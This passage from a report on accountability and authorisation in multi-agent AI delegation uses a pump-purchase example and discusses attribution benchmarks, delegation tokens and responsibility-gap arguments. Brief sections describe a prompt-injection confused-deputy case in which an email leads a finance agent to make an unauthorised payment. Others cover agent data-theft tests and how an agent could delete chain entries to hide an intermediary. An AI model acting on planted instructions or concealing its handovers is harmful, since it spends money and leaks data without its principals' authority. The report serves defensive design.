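Tracing accuracy was about the same for the single agent as for the teams. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from following a long series of choices by language models, which a central host would also have to record and explain. The comparison is rough because SWE-Agent did different tasks from the other two and 44 runs leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

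The researchers ran all three systems themselves, rather than splitting them across separate companies, and routed every request to a language model through software that kept a copy. The experiment therefore shows how well attribution works when one party holds all the records. The version without inputs and metadata is somewhat closer to what a client of opaque agents would see, but it still includes every agent's output. The firm in version B has only its own agent's output and that of one other. It would probably identify the culprit from its own log less often than the 54% in the table. Getting the other companies' logs might bring the rate back towards 66%, because the gap comes from divided ownership rather than from delegation between peers.

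### When there is no single culprit

The scores are also based on the assumption that each failure has one correct explanation. Kim and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They collected 289 records from systems and tasks like those in TraceElephant. Three experts independently judged every step of each record, and wrote down why a step was a failure and what the agent should have done instead. The experts disagreed about which step failed in up to about 60% of cases.

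Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of a good strategy. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web first and blame its decision to write code. Another may accept the code and blame a later step that used it badly. According to In and colleagues, several attributions can be valid at once, even if they name different agents.

Chen and colleagues' experts also disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their first, independent labels scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The experts then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed on one answer. Having one answer makes it possible to score a program, but the final label doesn't show whether a case was disputed. TraceElephant may therefore have marked some answers wrong that a competent expert would defend.

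In and colleagues go further and attribute the low scores in earlier work mainly to the benchmarks. They report that language models asked several times for an explanation find many of the causes that experts name, with similar reasoning. This is a fair criticism of tests that accept only one answer. But a test that accepts several is easier to pass, so a high score on it does not show that a model could settle a dispute in which only one company will pay.

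Who gets the blame can depend on how the culprit is defined. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one after which the run can no longer succeed. When the sourcing agent left out the inlet size, the run could still have succeeded, because the broker might have asked about the size or chosen a 40-millimetre pump by luck. Failure became unavoidable only when the broker ordered a 50-millimetre pump that nobody could return. Under a strict reading of the definition, the culprit is therefore the broker agent, which had never been told the right size.

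A replay could identify the sourcing agent as the cause instead. If an investigator restored "40 mm" to that agent's message and ran the broker again, the broker would probably order the right pump. Chen and colleagues also apply a rule that if a later agent has the job of checking for a certain error and misses it, the failure belongs to that agent, not to the one that made the error. If the firm had told its purchasing agent to confirm the inlet size before accepting an order, this rule might shift the blame to the firm. An investigator could therefore use the same records to blame any of the three companies, depending on which reasonable test they applied.

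This matters less to a developer than to someone assigning blame. A developer can act on several explanations at once, for instance by making the sourcing agent pass on every measurement and the broker ask for missing ones. If one explanation is wrong, the developer wastes some work. But suppose the firm had 100 failed purchases and sent the bill for each to the company whose agent a program had named. Even with full traces and 66% accuracy, about 34 bills would go to a company the experts would not have chosen.

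A program's verdict is more useful for deciding whom to question. In and colleagues rank the steps in a failed run by the share of experts who consider each one a failure. If all three experts pick the same step, the firm has good reason to start with the company whose agent took it. If they disagree, the firm has reason to question more than one company, because the disagreement may mean that several parties could have prevented the loss. It could ask the second company why its agent dropped the inlet size, and the third why its agent ordered an equivalent without asking for a size. The finance director could ask the maintenance manager why the purchasing agent accepted a confirmation that did not mention the size. Under Bovens's definition, all of them could owe an explanation, whichever one caused the loss.

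## Who authorised an action several delegations away

If the firm complains about the pump, the second company can reply that the firm's own agent asked it to buy one. The third company can say the same about the second, and the seller about the third. Each had a genuine request from its customer. The manager was the only person who approved anything, and she never dealt with the company that placed the order.

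### Identity, authority and intent

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. Intent is what the principal wanted, which she may never have stated. In version B, every recipient could authenticate its customer without learning much about the customer's authorisation or the principal's intent.

| Handover | What the recipient could confirm | What it could not confirm |
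|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent to sourcing agent | The request came from the firm | Whether the manager wanted an outside company to choose the pump |
| Sourcing agent to broker | The request came from the second company | Whether the firm had set any limits beyond the price |
| Broker to seller | The order came from a customer with a valid account | Whether anyone had approved a 50-millimetre pump |

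The manager approved a pump with a 40-millimetre inlet for under 5,000 euros. The pump ordered cost 4,650 euros, which was within her approval, but its inlet was the wrong size, so the order was unauthorised even though every login was valid. The pump also could not be returned. She had said nothing about returns, so that condition alone would not have made the order unauthorised, though it was probably not what she wanted.

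### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its authority to do something they aren't authorised to do themselves. Similarly, a hotel porter with a master key might open room 12 for a guest who has booked room 21. The guest could not have opened the door alone, and the lock can't detect the mistake because it checks only the key.

In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The finance agent has valid credentials, so it pays. The payment service can identify the agent calling it, but receives no information that the request came from a stranger's email.

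Nobody tricked the broker in version B, but the seller was in much the same position as the payment service. A central host can also be a confused deputy, because it may hold credentials for dozens of tools while its model reads web pages that anyone could have written.

One remedy is to make each request carry its own authority and let the agent acting on it use no other. The agent then can't use its own broader permissions to do something the requester isn't allowed to do. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that does this at every step from the user to the final tool.

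### Passing authority along

An agent usually shows its authority with an access token, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission. A token normally has an expiry time and a scope, such as "place orders". If the purchasing agent gave its token to the sourcing agent, which passed it to the broker, all three would have the same power, and the seller's records would name the wrong agent.

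On-behalf-of exchange avoids this impersonation. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* that an agent presents its own credential and the user's token to an authorisation server, which issues a new token that names the user and the agent in separate fields. Nested fields can name a longer chain of agents. However, *Bounded Agents* points out that recording a chain does not reduce the authority that passes along it.

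A signed chain can do both. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a design in which an agent that delegates part of its task issues a new token tied to its own. The service at the end checks that each grant only tightens the limits of the one before. If Scopeᵢ is the set of actions that agent *i* may take, the rule is

Scopeᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Scopeᵢ

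Applying this rule at every handover gives Scopeₙ ⊆ Scope₀, so the last agent cannot do anything the principal did not allow, however long the chain is.

In the pump example, Scope₀ contains every purchase of a pump with a 40-millimetre inlet for under 5,000 euros. The sourcing agent could narrow this to sellers in one country. It could not drop the inlet size, because the scope would then include equivalent pumps with other inlet sizes. If the sourcing agent left the inlet size out of a token, as it did in its message, it would be widening the scope illegally, and the seller's software could reject the order.

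This works only if someone has written the inlet size into the token in a form that the seller's software can interpret. Surapani and colleagues regard the lack of a shared vocabulary for such limits as an open problem. A token that permitted "purchases under 5,000 euros" would have allowed the purchase of the wrong pump. *SentinelAgent* (2026) proposes tokens that also hold the principal's intent, both as text and as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. But a sentence specifying "40 mm" is so similar to one specifying "50 mm" that a comparison of meanings might easily miss the difference.

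A service also has to check that permissions narrowed with each delegation, since a valid list of participants does not prove it. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built a medical reimbursement system with four parties: a client, a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent. The system rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack. In the fifteenth, which tested the path check alone, the researchers expanded the hospital's scope to include approving reimbursements. The check accepted the change because it covered only the order of the participants and the destination.

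In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent raised the maximum payment from 120 to 9,000 euros, and the insurer's agent accepted the result. The components that created or checked the evidence of authority shared one secret key, so any party that could verify the evidence could also forge it. Public-key signatures, like those on Agent Cards, would remove this weakness. The full set of checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network time. However, the four parties knew the path in advance, unlike the firm in version B.

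When work passes between companies, an ordinary signed chain can record the handover with only the receiving company's authorisation, according to *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026). A thief with the broker's key could therefore invent a job from the second company. The paper's alternative requires both companies to sign, so the thief would also need the second company's key.

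### Human Delegation Provenance

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, in which a six-part token accompanies a task from a person to the last agent. The protocol is also an individual submission to the IETF, which has not adopted it as a standard.

| Part | Contents | Possible entry for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The protocol version | 0.1 |
| Header | Token number, times of issue and expiry, session identifier, and optionally the token it replaces | Issued at 09:00, expires in 24 hours (the default) |
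| Principal | An identifier for the person and its type, and optionally a name and proof that she is human | The manager's staff number |
| Scope | Her intent in free text, the sensitivity of the data, and whether agents may send data out or store it, with optional lists of tools and resources and a maximum number of handovers | "Replace pump, 40 mm inlet, under 5,000 euros"; three handovers |
| Chain | For each handover, its number, the agent, the time, a summary of the action, the previous handover and a signature | One entry each for the purchasing, sourcing and broker agents |
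| Signature | The key's identifier, the algorithm and the signature on the original token | The firm's signature |

A recipient checks, in order, the version, the expiry time, the original signature, the numbering of the handovers, their signatures, the maximum number of handovers and the session. It can do this offline because it needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the current time. Each handover's signature covers all the earlier ones, much as in a hash-chained log.

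HDP's threat model covers attackers who plant instructions in an agent's input, copy or replay tokens, alter them, or insert false handovers. It assumes the attackers lack the issuer's private key and cannot tamper with session setup. Under these assumptions, a recipient can detect an action with no token or with a token whose scope someone has changed, but not whether a genuine agent has written a misleading summary of what it is about to do.

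HDP records the scope but does not enforce it. It has no field for a spending limit, so the 5,000-euro limit would sit in the free text along with the inlet size. All seven checks would pass for the 50-millimetre pump. An agent cannot narrow the scope for the next one either, a limitation that *InterSAGE* (2026) also identifies. *InterSAGE* contrasts HDP with the proposed Agent Identity Protocol, whose tokens contain rules that recipients evaluate at each handover.

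Version 0.1 of HDP signs every entry with the issuer's key. As Dalugoda acknowledges, the signature shows that the issuer recorded a handover, not that the named agent made it. Surapani and colleagues credit HDP with more than this, namely proving which key holder made each handover. To record a handover in version B, the broker would need either the firm's private key, with which it could sign anything in the firm's name, or a signature from the firm's own system. Requesting a signature would tell the firm about the broker before the order went out, but it would also involve the firm's system in every handover, which removes some of the independence that peer delegation is meant to offer. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2.

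The checks also do not detect entries deleted from the end of the chain, because the earlier signatures remain valid and the numbering has no holes. An agent could therefore delete the most recent entries to hide an intermediary or stay under the maximum number of handovers.

Dalugoda says that checking a chain of ten handovers takes under 2 milliseconds and that the token is 4 to 8 kilobytes, but describes no benchmark behind these figures. Dalugoda also works for Helixar, which publishes the software. The speed is plausible given what Donno and colleagues measured on a similar design, but what the checks leave out matters more.

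### Three agents and one budget

Suppose the purchasing agent asks three sub-agents to find a pump and gives each a token for purchases under the manager's full limit. Every token obeys the subset rule, because it permits only purchases that the purchasing agent could have made itself. Yet together the sub-agents can spend almost 15,000 euros. The rule does not cap their total spending, because it only compares each agent's permitted actions with those of the agent above it.

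A shared counter works better than dividing the money in advance, which would leave each sub-agent with about 1,667 euros, too little to buy the pump. The counter starts at 5,000 euros, and each sub-agent must reserve the price before it orders. Once the first has reserved 4,650 euros, only 350 remain, and the others' requests fail. The counter has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, two sub-agents could both read a balance of 5,000 euros and both order a pump.

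*Bounded Agents* keeps its budgets outside the model and updates them before each action. It proves that the harm an agent can do never increases from one delegation to the next. But the proof covers only a single chain from parent to child, so three sibling agents with separate counters would each satisfy it. Whoever builds the system has to make the siblings share a counter. The design also caps irreversible effects, which could limit the firm to one non-refundable order, whatever the price.

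In version B, someone has to keep the counter and every order has to go through it. The firm's bank could do this without reading the agents' messages if all the agents paid from one account with a 5,000-euro limit. So a firm can control total spending centrally while its agents delegate as peers. The limit fails if brokers buy on their own credit and send invoices later, because the bank would learn about the orders too late.

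Information is harder to budget than money. An agent allowed to read confidential documents and send emails can leak secrets without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* addresses this with a list of forbidden combinations, which agents further down the chain can only add to. Its tests inserted an attacker's tool call directly, as if the attack had already manipulated the model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, data theft fell from 75–100% of cases to none, but the agents' success at their assigned tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Someone also has to identify each dangerous combination in advance. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits the total use of information to what the original task requires.

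### Withdrawing authority after the work has spread

Suppose the manager finds a spare pump in the storeroom at 09:15 and cancels the job. The broker received its instructions at 09:10 and will place the order at 09:21. A request to cancel has to pass through the sourcing agent and may arrive too late. Withdrawing the broker's authority could stop the order even if the broker never receives the cancellation, provided that the seller or the payment service checks whether that authority is still valid.

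The simplest method is to let tokens expire. HDP relies on this and has no list of withdrawn tokens, so under the default lifetime of 24 hours the manager's authority would still look valid at 09:21. Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes where security matters more. A ten-minute token issued to the broker at 09:10 would have expired one minute before the order. But the job took 26 minutes, so the agents would have to renew short-lived tokens, which would make them depend on a connection to the issuer.

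Another method is to check for revocation each time authority is used. In *AgentCap* (2026), the verifier works back from the last token to the first, checking every link without relying on earlier results. If the firm revoked the sourcing agent's authority at 09:15, the broker's authority would fail at the next check. But the verifier needs current information about every link, so if one company's system is down, it must risk either refusing a legitimate order or accepting a cancelled one.

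Otsuka and colleagues describe the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, which lets an issuer notify subscribed services as soon as it withdraws access. But a seller that the broker found a minute ago is unlikely to have subscribed to the firm's notifications. This problem comes from how recently the broker found the seller, not from whether the system is peer-to-peer or centrally orchestrated.

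Authority can also outlast its purpose. After the pump has shipped, a token for "purchases under 5,000 euros" would still permit a second purchase unless it were limited to one use. Withdrawing authority does not reverse an order that the seller has already accepted.

### Proof at the third or fourth handover

Otsuka and colleagues claimed in April 2026 that "no deployed protocol can cryptographically prove" which person authorised which agent to take which action at the third or fourth handover. In version B, the order to the seller is the third handover.

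The newer designs do not refute this. Donno and colleagues carried authority across three handovers, but in a prototype on one computer, where an intermediary could forge the evidence. HDP has published software, but version 0.1 does not prove which agent acted. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses several of the relevant identity standards in production. They present this as evidence that companies can authenticate their software at scale, but authenticating software does not prove a chain of authority.

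Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed work up to mid-2026, are slightly more cautious. They found "few documented deployments" that reliably let people trace an agent's actions to a person, keep them within what that person delegated, and contest them afterwards. Companies don't have to document their internal systems, so neither review can rule out such a system.

Payment mandates come closest to getting around this problem. Tomašev and colleagues describe AP2, a payment protocol in which a principal signs a mandate authorising an agent to spend money. If the manager's mandate reached the payment service with the order, the service could check her signature directly, however many agents had handled the job. The mandate would cap the loss and prove that she authorised the spending, but it would not prove that anyone authorised each agent in between. If it stated only an amount, it would also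 cover the purchase of the wrong pump. Tomašev and colleagues add that AP2 can't verify whether an agent did the task well, has no built-in escrow and offers no way to claw money back.

As of April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had confirmed this gap and started work on it, but had not filled it. Its February 2026 concept paper names agent authentication, authorisation and non-repudiation (evidence that stops a party from denying what it did) among its areas of focus. Otsuka and colleagues report that the paper contains no guidance on implementation, and a related standards initiative began only that month.

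Otsuka and colleagues conclude that multi-agent systems will remain "fundamentally unaccountable" until every handover carries cryptographic proof and limits that no agent can widen. The claim is most plausible for chains that cross company boundaries, where, as with logs, no single operator can impose common keys and a common vocabulary for limits. Even there it goes too far, because the firm could still use a contract to make the second company answer for its subcontractors.

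### Delegating only what someone can verify

Proof of authority would show that the broker was allowed to buy a pump, but not that it bought a suitable one. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework proposed by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is meant to cover both. They report no experiments with it.

Under "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a task only if someone can precisely verify the outcome. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent splits the task into smaller ones until each can be verified by an available check, such as a software test or a mathematical proof. The parties agree on the check before work begins, and the payment stays in escrow until the result passes.

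In a chain, each agent verifies the work of the agent below and passes the signed evidence up. The firm would check the sourcing agent's result, along with evidence that the sourcing agent had checked the broker's result. The framework also includes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for what happens further down the chain or stop and get fresh authority from the principal. The sourcing agent could not then hand the job to a broker and blame the broker for the result.

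The rule suits the pump well, because the broker could send the seller's data sheet and the purchasing agent could compare the inlet with the manager's 40 millimetres. The agent has to do this before ordering, because the firm can't return the pump. A central host could apply the same check to the catalogue's answer, so the benefit comes from agreeing on a test rather than from either design.

Suppose the firm asks an agent whether to repair its twelve ageing pumps or replace them over the next ten years. The agent can delegate counting past breakdowns, collecting prices and doing the arithmetic, and someone can verify each result. But the recommendation also depends on how long the old pumps will last and how much the firm should pay to avoid a stoppage. Splitting the task further produces more facts to check, but someone still has to weigh them. Every result could pass its check even if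 the report omits that the manufacturer will soon stop making spare parts.

A strict reading of the rule would forbid the firm to delegate this question. It would also exclude much of the advice companies buy from engineers and lawyers, and answering the question in-house would not make the answer easier to verify. Tomašev and colleagues are less strict elsewhere in the framework, where they allow hard-to-verify tasks to go to highly trusted agents or to proceed under expensive human oversight. For subjective work, they propose that the agent post a bond and that a panel of human experts or AI agents settle disputes.

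On this looser reading, a task is verifiable if the parties have agreed who will judge it and by what standard. A panel could decide whether the report considered spare parts and explained its assumptions. This guarantees quality less strongly than a software test does, but it gives the firm a forum where the adviser must justify its work and may lose money.

The forum may close too early, though. If the advice turns out to be bad in year six, the dispute period will probably have ended and the adviser will have its bond back. The framework then leaves only a lower reputation score for the agent, and the company that ran it may already have replaced it with another under a new name.

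## The argument that no one is responsible

A panel can make an adviser justify its work only if some adviser should answer for that work. Several writers on AI doubt that there always is one. They argue that agents acting on their own can cause harm for which nobody is morally responsible. The argument has two premises when applied to peer-to-peer delegation.

1. The control premise: a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it.
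2. The delegation premise: when agents choose their partners at run time, no person can foresee or control the outcome.
3. Conclusion: no person is morally responsible for the outcome.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, and both look plausible in version B. The manager did not know the broker existed, the second company did not know which pump the broker would pick, and nobody at the third company knew the inlet size mattered.

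Even if no one is responsible, that would not establish an accountability gap, because people sometimes answer for things they could neither foresee nor control, as when a minister resigns over a lost file. To show that there is a gap, a defender of the argument must also claim that it is unjust to make such people answer.

### One learning machine

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, accepts that addition and supplies the control premise. He starts from ordinary machines, which come with a manual describing what they will do. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

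A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, which disrupts the usual way of assigning responsibility. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and it could not have removed all such errors beforehand because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

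None of this requires a second agent. The language model in version A may also behave in ways its developer didn't expect, though usually because of what is in its context, not because it retrained itself during the job. If Matthias's argument works, it already applies to a central host.

Matthias notes that an autonomous agent acts outside its creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may learn of a fault too late to intervene. Run-time delegation adds to this problem because each handover to an unfamiliar company takes the work further out of the firm's sight. Delegation also means that no person reads a manual. In version B, the closest thing to one is the sourcing agent's card, which only the purchasing agent's model read. Nobody at the firm accepted responsibility for the sourcing agent in the way a buyer does by studying a machine and switching it on, although somebody did switch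 on the purchasing agent.

### Many hands

The argument's other source concerns human officials rather than intelligent machines. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He called this the problem of many hands, but he did not conclude that nobody is responsible. He rejected the usual responses of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group, and proposed judging each official by what that official caused and willed.

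Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), she listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, alongside treating software bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. In the dispute over the pump, the second company could use all four by saying that the broker chose the pump, that every agent drops details sometimes, that the AI made the decision, and that its terms exclude liability. Only the excuse about the broker depends on delegation to another company.

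Recent writers often combine the problem of many hands with Matthias's responsibility gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control of an agent, which makes it hard to blame one individual. That is a weaker claim than Matthias's, which is that in some cases nobody is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that denies the gap, illustrates the difference with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what.

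Run-time delegation makes it harder to find who is responsible. A ferry's crew and a ministry's officials have names and posts before anything goes wrong, whereas the group of contributors in version B forms during the job, and its members may never learn of one another. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* adds that a chain of command eases the problem in human organisations and that multi-agent systems have none. The paper overlooks the operators. Each of the three companies has managers with authority over its own agent, although version B has no chain of command across all three.

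*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that a system of many agents may have "no unique and logical end to a chain of responsibility". But as with the ferry, several people in such a chain can each have done something wrong.

A theorem by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, reported in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), seems to give only weak support for a central host. It concerns groups that judge options on several criteria, such as a committee choosing between job candidates. If the group's procedure always leaves someone responsible for the outcome, and never fragments responsibility by making different people responsible for different features of it, then one person must be dictating the decision. Delegation between companies is not a vote, so the theorem applies only by analogy. Even then, it requires a dictator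 only if fragmentation is unacceptable, and in version B fragmentation seems reasonable because the second and third companies made different mistakes. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees argued that writers are too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short when people act jointly.

### Does responsibility require control?

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* tests the control premise with the case of a driver who has epilepsy. He knows a seizure could make him lose control of the car, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during a seizure. According to the chapter, he is responsible even though he had no control at the moment of the crash, because he knowingly took the risk.

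A defender of the gap can accept this verdict, since the driver had control when he decided to get into the car. The defender can amend the control premise to require only that a person could foresee and control the outcome at some point. But this makes the delegation premise much harder to defend, because it is no longer enough that nobody could control the broker's order at 09:21. The defender also has to show that nobody had made a relevant choice earlier, including when they set up the agents.

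Responsibility that comes with a role challenges the argument more directly. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) borrows Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child despite driving with due care. Kiener argues that the driver still owes the child's parents an answer, because a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. It may be enough for the driver to say that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. If he walked away, saying that the accident had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents again.

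Kiener extends this to cases in which several people each contribute a little. In one, an engineer's software mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear weather and speeds up a self-driving car whose owner has fitted tyres with poor grip. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. The engineer and the owner must each answer for the whole crash, because one person's contribution doesn't excuse the other's. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. In version B, the second and third companies both contributed to the wrong purchase, and each sells a service that includes guarding against wrong parts. The seller contributed too, but it supplied what the broker ordered and probably had no duty to ask what the pump was for.

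Defenders of the gap can object that Kiener has changed the subject from blame to explanation. He accepts that the lorry driver can escape blame by showing that he took care, and that most philosophers do not recognise faultless answerability as a genuine form of moral responsibility. But explanation was part of the subject from the start, since Matthias opens by saying that judging a person responsible may mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. Kiener's condition is also close to the first half of Bovens's definition, the duty to explain and justify. The second half, the possibility of consequences, needs a further basis such as fault, a contract or a law.

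### Choosing an agent that may delegate

On a narrow reading, the delegation premise is true. Nobody could have foreseen that this broker would order this pump from this seller. But people rarely foresee harm in such detail, and we still hold them responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that the user of a self-driving car cannot know when or where it will hit someone, but knows, or ought to know, that it might.

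Whoever set up the firm's purchasing agent let it delegate to unknown agents and commit money without showing anyone the order. That person could have limited it to approved partners, capped the number of handovers, or required an offer before any purchase. They could also have foreseen the likely kinds of harm, such as a lost detail, an unsuitable part or a nonrefundable purchase.

Suppose each handover has a 1% chance of losing an important detail and the firm makes 1,000 purchases a year. The firm should expect about 10 faulty orders a year if each purchase involves one handover, and about 30 if each involves three. It cannot predict which orders will go wrong or, without a cap on handovers, how many each order will involve, but it can see that letting agents delegate freely raises the risk.

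Matthias anticipates this reply and argues that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running within 1% of their best performance, does not rule out errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. The statistic cannot explain a particular failure. But a firm that expects 30 faulty orders a year and still lets its agents buy non-returnable goods unchecked has made a decision that it can be asked to justify.

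Matthias also accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. That may be true of a vehicle on Mars, which nobody can steer in real time, but it is not true of the pump, because the manager could have phoned a supplier.

A sensible version of this standard counts only harms that someone could foresee specifically enough to take a precaution. Without that limit, a defender might object that the standard makes everyone responsible for everything, since some harm is foreseeable from almost anything. Someone who foresees that an agent may drop a measurement can compare the order with the instruction, but knowing only that AI may cause harm gives them no particular precaution to take.

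It can also be unclear how much precaution is enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that engineers have settled standards of reasonable care for bridges and buildings, but that people dispute whether anyone can set such standards for AI. An early user of delegating agents may therefore have a better excuse than a later one. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that people often treat an agent's owner as responsible, although agents do not reliably behave as if they answer to that owner. A defender could cite this as evidence that owners lack control, but once the problem is public, owners can foresee it.

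*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that there may still be a gap in blame when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Suppose hundreds of unrelated firms' agents pick the same broker one morning and together buy up a valve that a hospital urgently needs. If no agents had ever done this before and reasonable enquiries would not have revealed the danger, it would be unfair to blame any of the firms, though they would have a much weaker excuse if it happened again.

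### Four gaps instead of one

Each of the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish has its own causes, and the pump shows how they come apart.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone to blame, because everybody has a legitimate excuse | All three companies tested their agents well, and the inlet size disappeared through a fluke |
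| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to one another | The manager cannot tell the finance director why the agents chose this pump |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | The buyer is a public water company, and the broker will not disclose how its agent works |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Staff at each company assume that another company checks the measurements |

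The argument about control concerns only culpability, so refuting it leaves the other three gaps open. The gap in active responsibility may be the most serious of these in version B, because every handover gives each company another party to rely on. The companies could narrow this gap by agreeing in advance which of them will compare the order with the original request.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject both Matthias's "fatalism", which treats the gap as new and intractable, and the "deflationism" of those who see no new problem. They point out that bureaucracies and corporations created gaps in culpability long before AI, and that AI adds unpredictability and opacity. They think some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but that a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads can be culpable for that decision. The same reasoning applies to a manager who knowingly lets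 an unpredictable agent spend money.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can encompass new technological entities. That process might well include questioning and correcting an agent. But like the delivery robot in the earthquake scenario, the sourcing agent would lose nothing if the firm blamed it and could not refund the money, so a person or a company would still have to answer for what it did.

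*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a gap, if one existed, might not matter much. Punishment helps prevent repetition, but a technical repair can too. The second company could make its agent forward every measurement even if no one took the blame. This is a good point about prevention, but the company needs a reason to pay for the repair. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can routinely escape blame have less incentive to take care.

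### Changing one feature at a time

In Version B, the agents have three different operators, choose their partners at run time, and are opaque. If people at all three companies could have known that agents sometimes drop details, responsibility is divided among the companies. The firm is responsible for letting its agent buy unchecked, the second company for running an agent that left out the inlet size, and the third for running one that bought an equivalent without asking about size. The table changes one feature at a time.

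| Change | What people could foresee or control | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The firm operates all three agents | The firm can instruct every agent and test the whole chain | The firm, for the whole outcome |
| The companies fix their partners in advance | The firm can examine the broker and agree who checks what | All three, but the firm can no longer plead ignorance of the broker |
| The agents are open | The firm can see that the request to the broker lacks the inlet size | All three, with a larger share for the firm if it had time to act |

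The verdict changes most when one company operates all the agents. Three separate companies would each control their own agent, and none would control the combination. A single company's management has authority over every link, even though the agents still choose one another at run time and no host sees every message. Its maintenance and IT departments may still blame each other, but that is Thompson's problem of many hands in its original setting, a single organisation.

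Fixing the partners in advance has a smaller effect. The sourcing agent may still drop the inlet size, and the model is no more predictable. But a person has chosen the broker, and the companies have had a chance to agree on their duties to one another. If the broker is incompetent, the firm can ask who selected it and why.

Openness mainly changes what the firm can find out. The second company is equally responsible for the missing measurement whether or not its agent's messages are open to the firm. The firm's share of responsibility grows only if it could realistically have used what it saw. Eleven minutes passed between the request to the broker and the order, which is plenty of time for an automatic comparison but not for a manager who had no reason to be watching.

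Changing a system's structure alone affects responsibility less than changing who owns its agents. Suppose a host at the firm picks an unfamiliar catalogue tool at run time, and the tool's hidden agent consults a broker owned by a third company. If the broker returns the wrong part, responsibility is again divided among three companies. The order passes through the host, so the firm bears a larger share if nobody built a check there.

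A missing owner would be worse than any of these. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that some AI agents may have no human operator, and that such an agent could keep running for a long time without oversight. If the broker agent had no operator, nobody would answer for its choice of pump. The second company would still have to explain why its agent could deal with a broker that had no identifiable owner, and the firm would have to explain why its own agent could start such a chain. A host that called a tool with no owner would create the same problem.

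## How the law assigns responsibility across several companies

A court hearing a claim for the price of the pump has to decide who bears the 4,650 euros, because dismissing the claim leaves the loss with the firm. The law therefore needs rules for assigning a loss even when nobody clearly deserves blame. For example, under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of US common law that courts often follow, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them well.

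An AI system's lack of intentions doesn't prevent the law from assigning responsibility either. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has always involved more than someone's state of mind. Courts infer it from conduct and, as the law firm Jones Walker points out in a summary of the article, impute it to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would similarly attribute what AI systems do to identifiable human principals. Legally, that answers Matthias's worry about unpredictable machines, because a company can owe money for something that nobody there foresaw. In version B, though, three companies are identifiable, and the firm still has to know which to sue and on what ground.

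### One company and one chatbot

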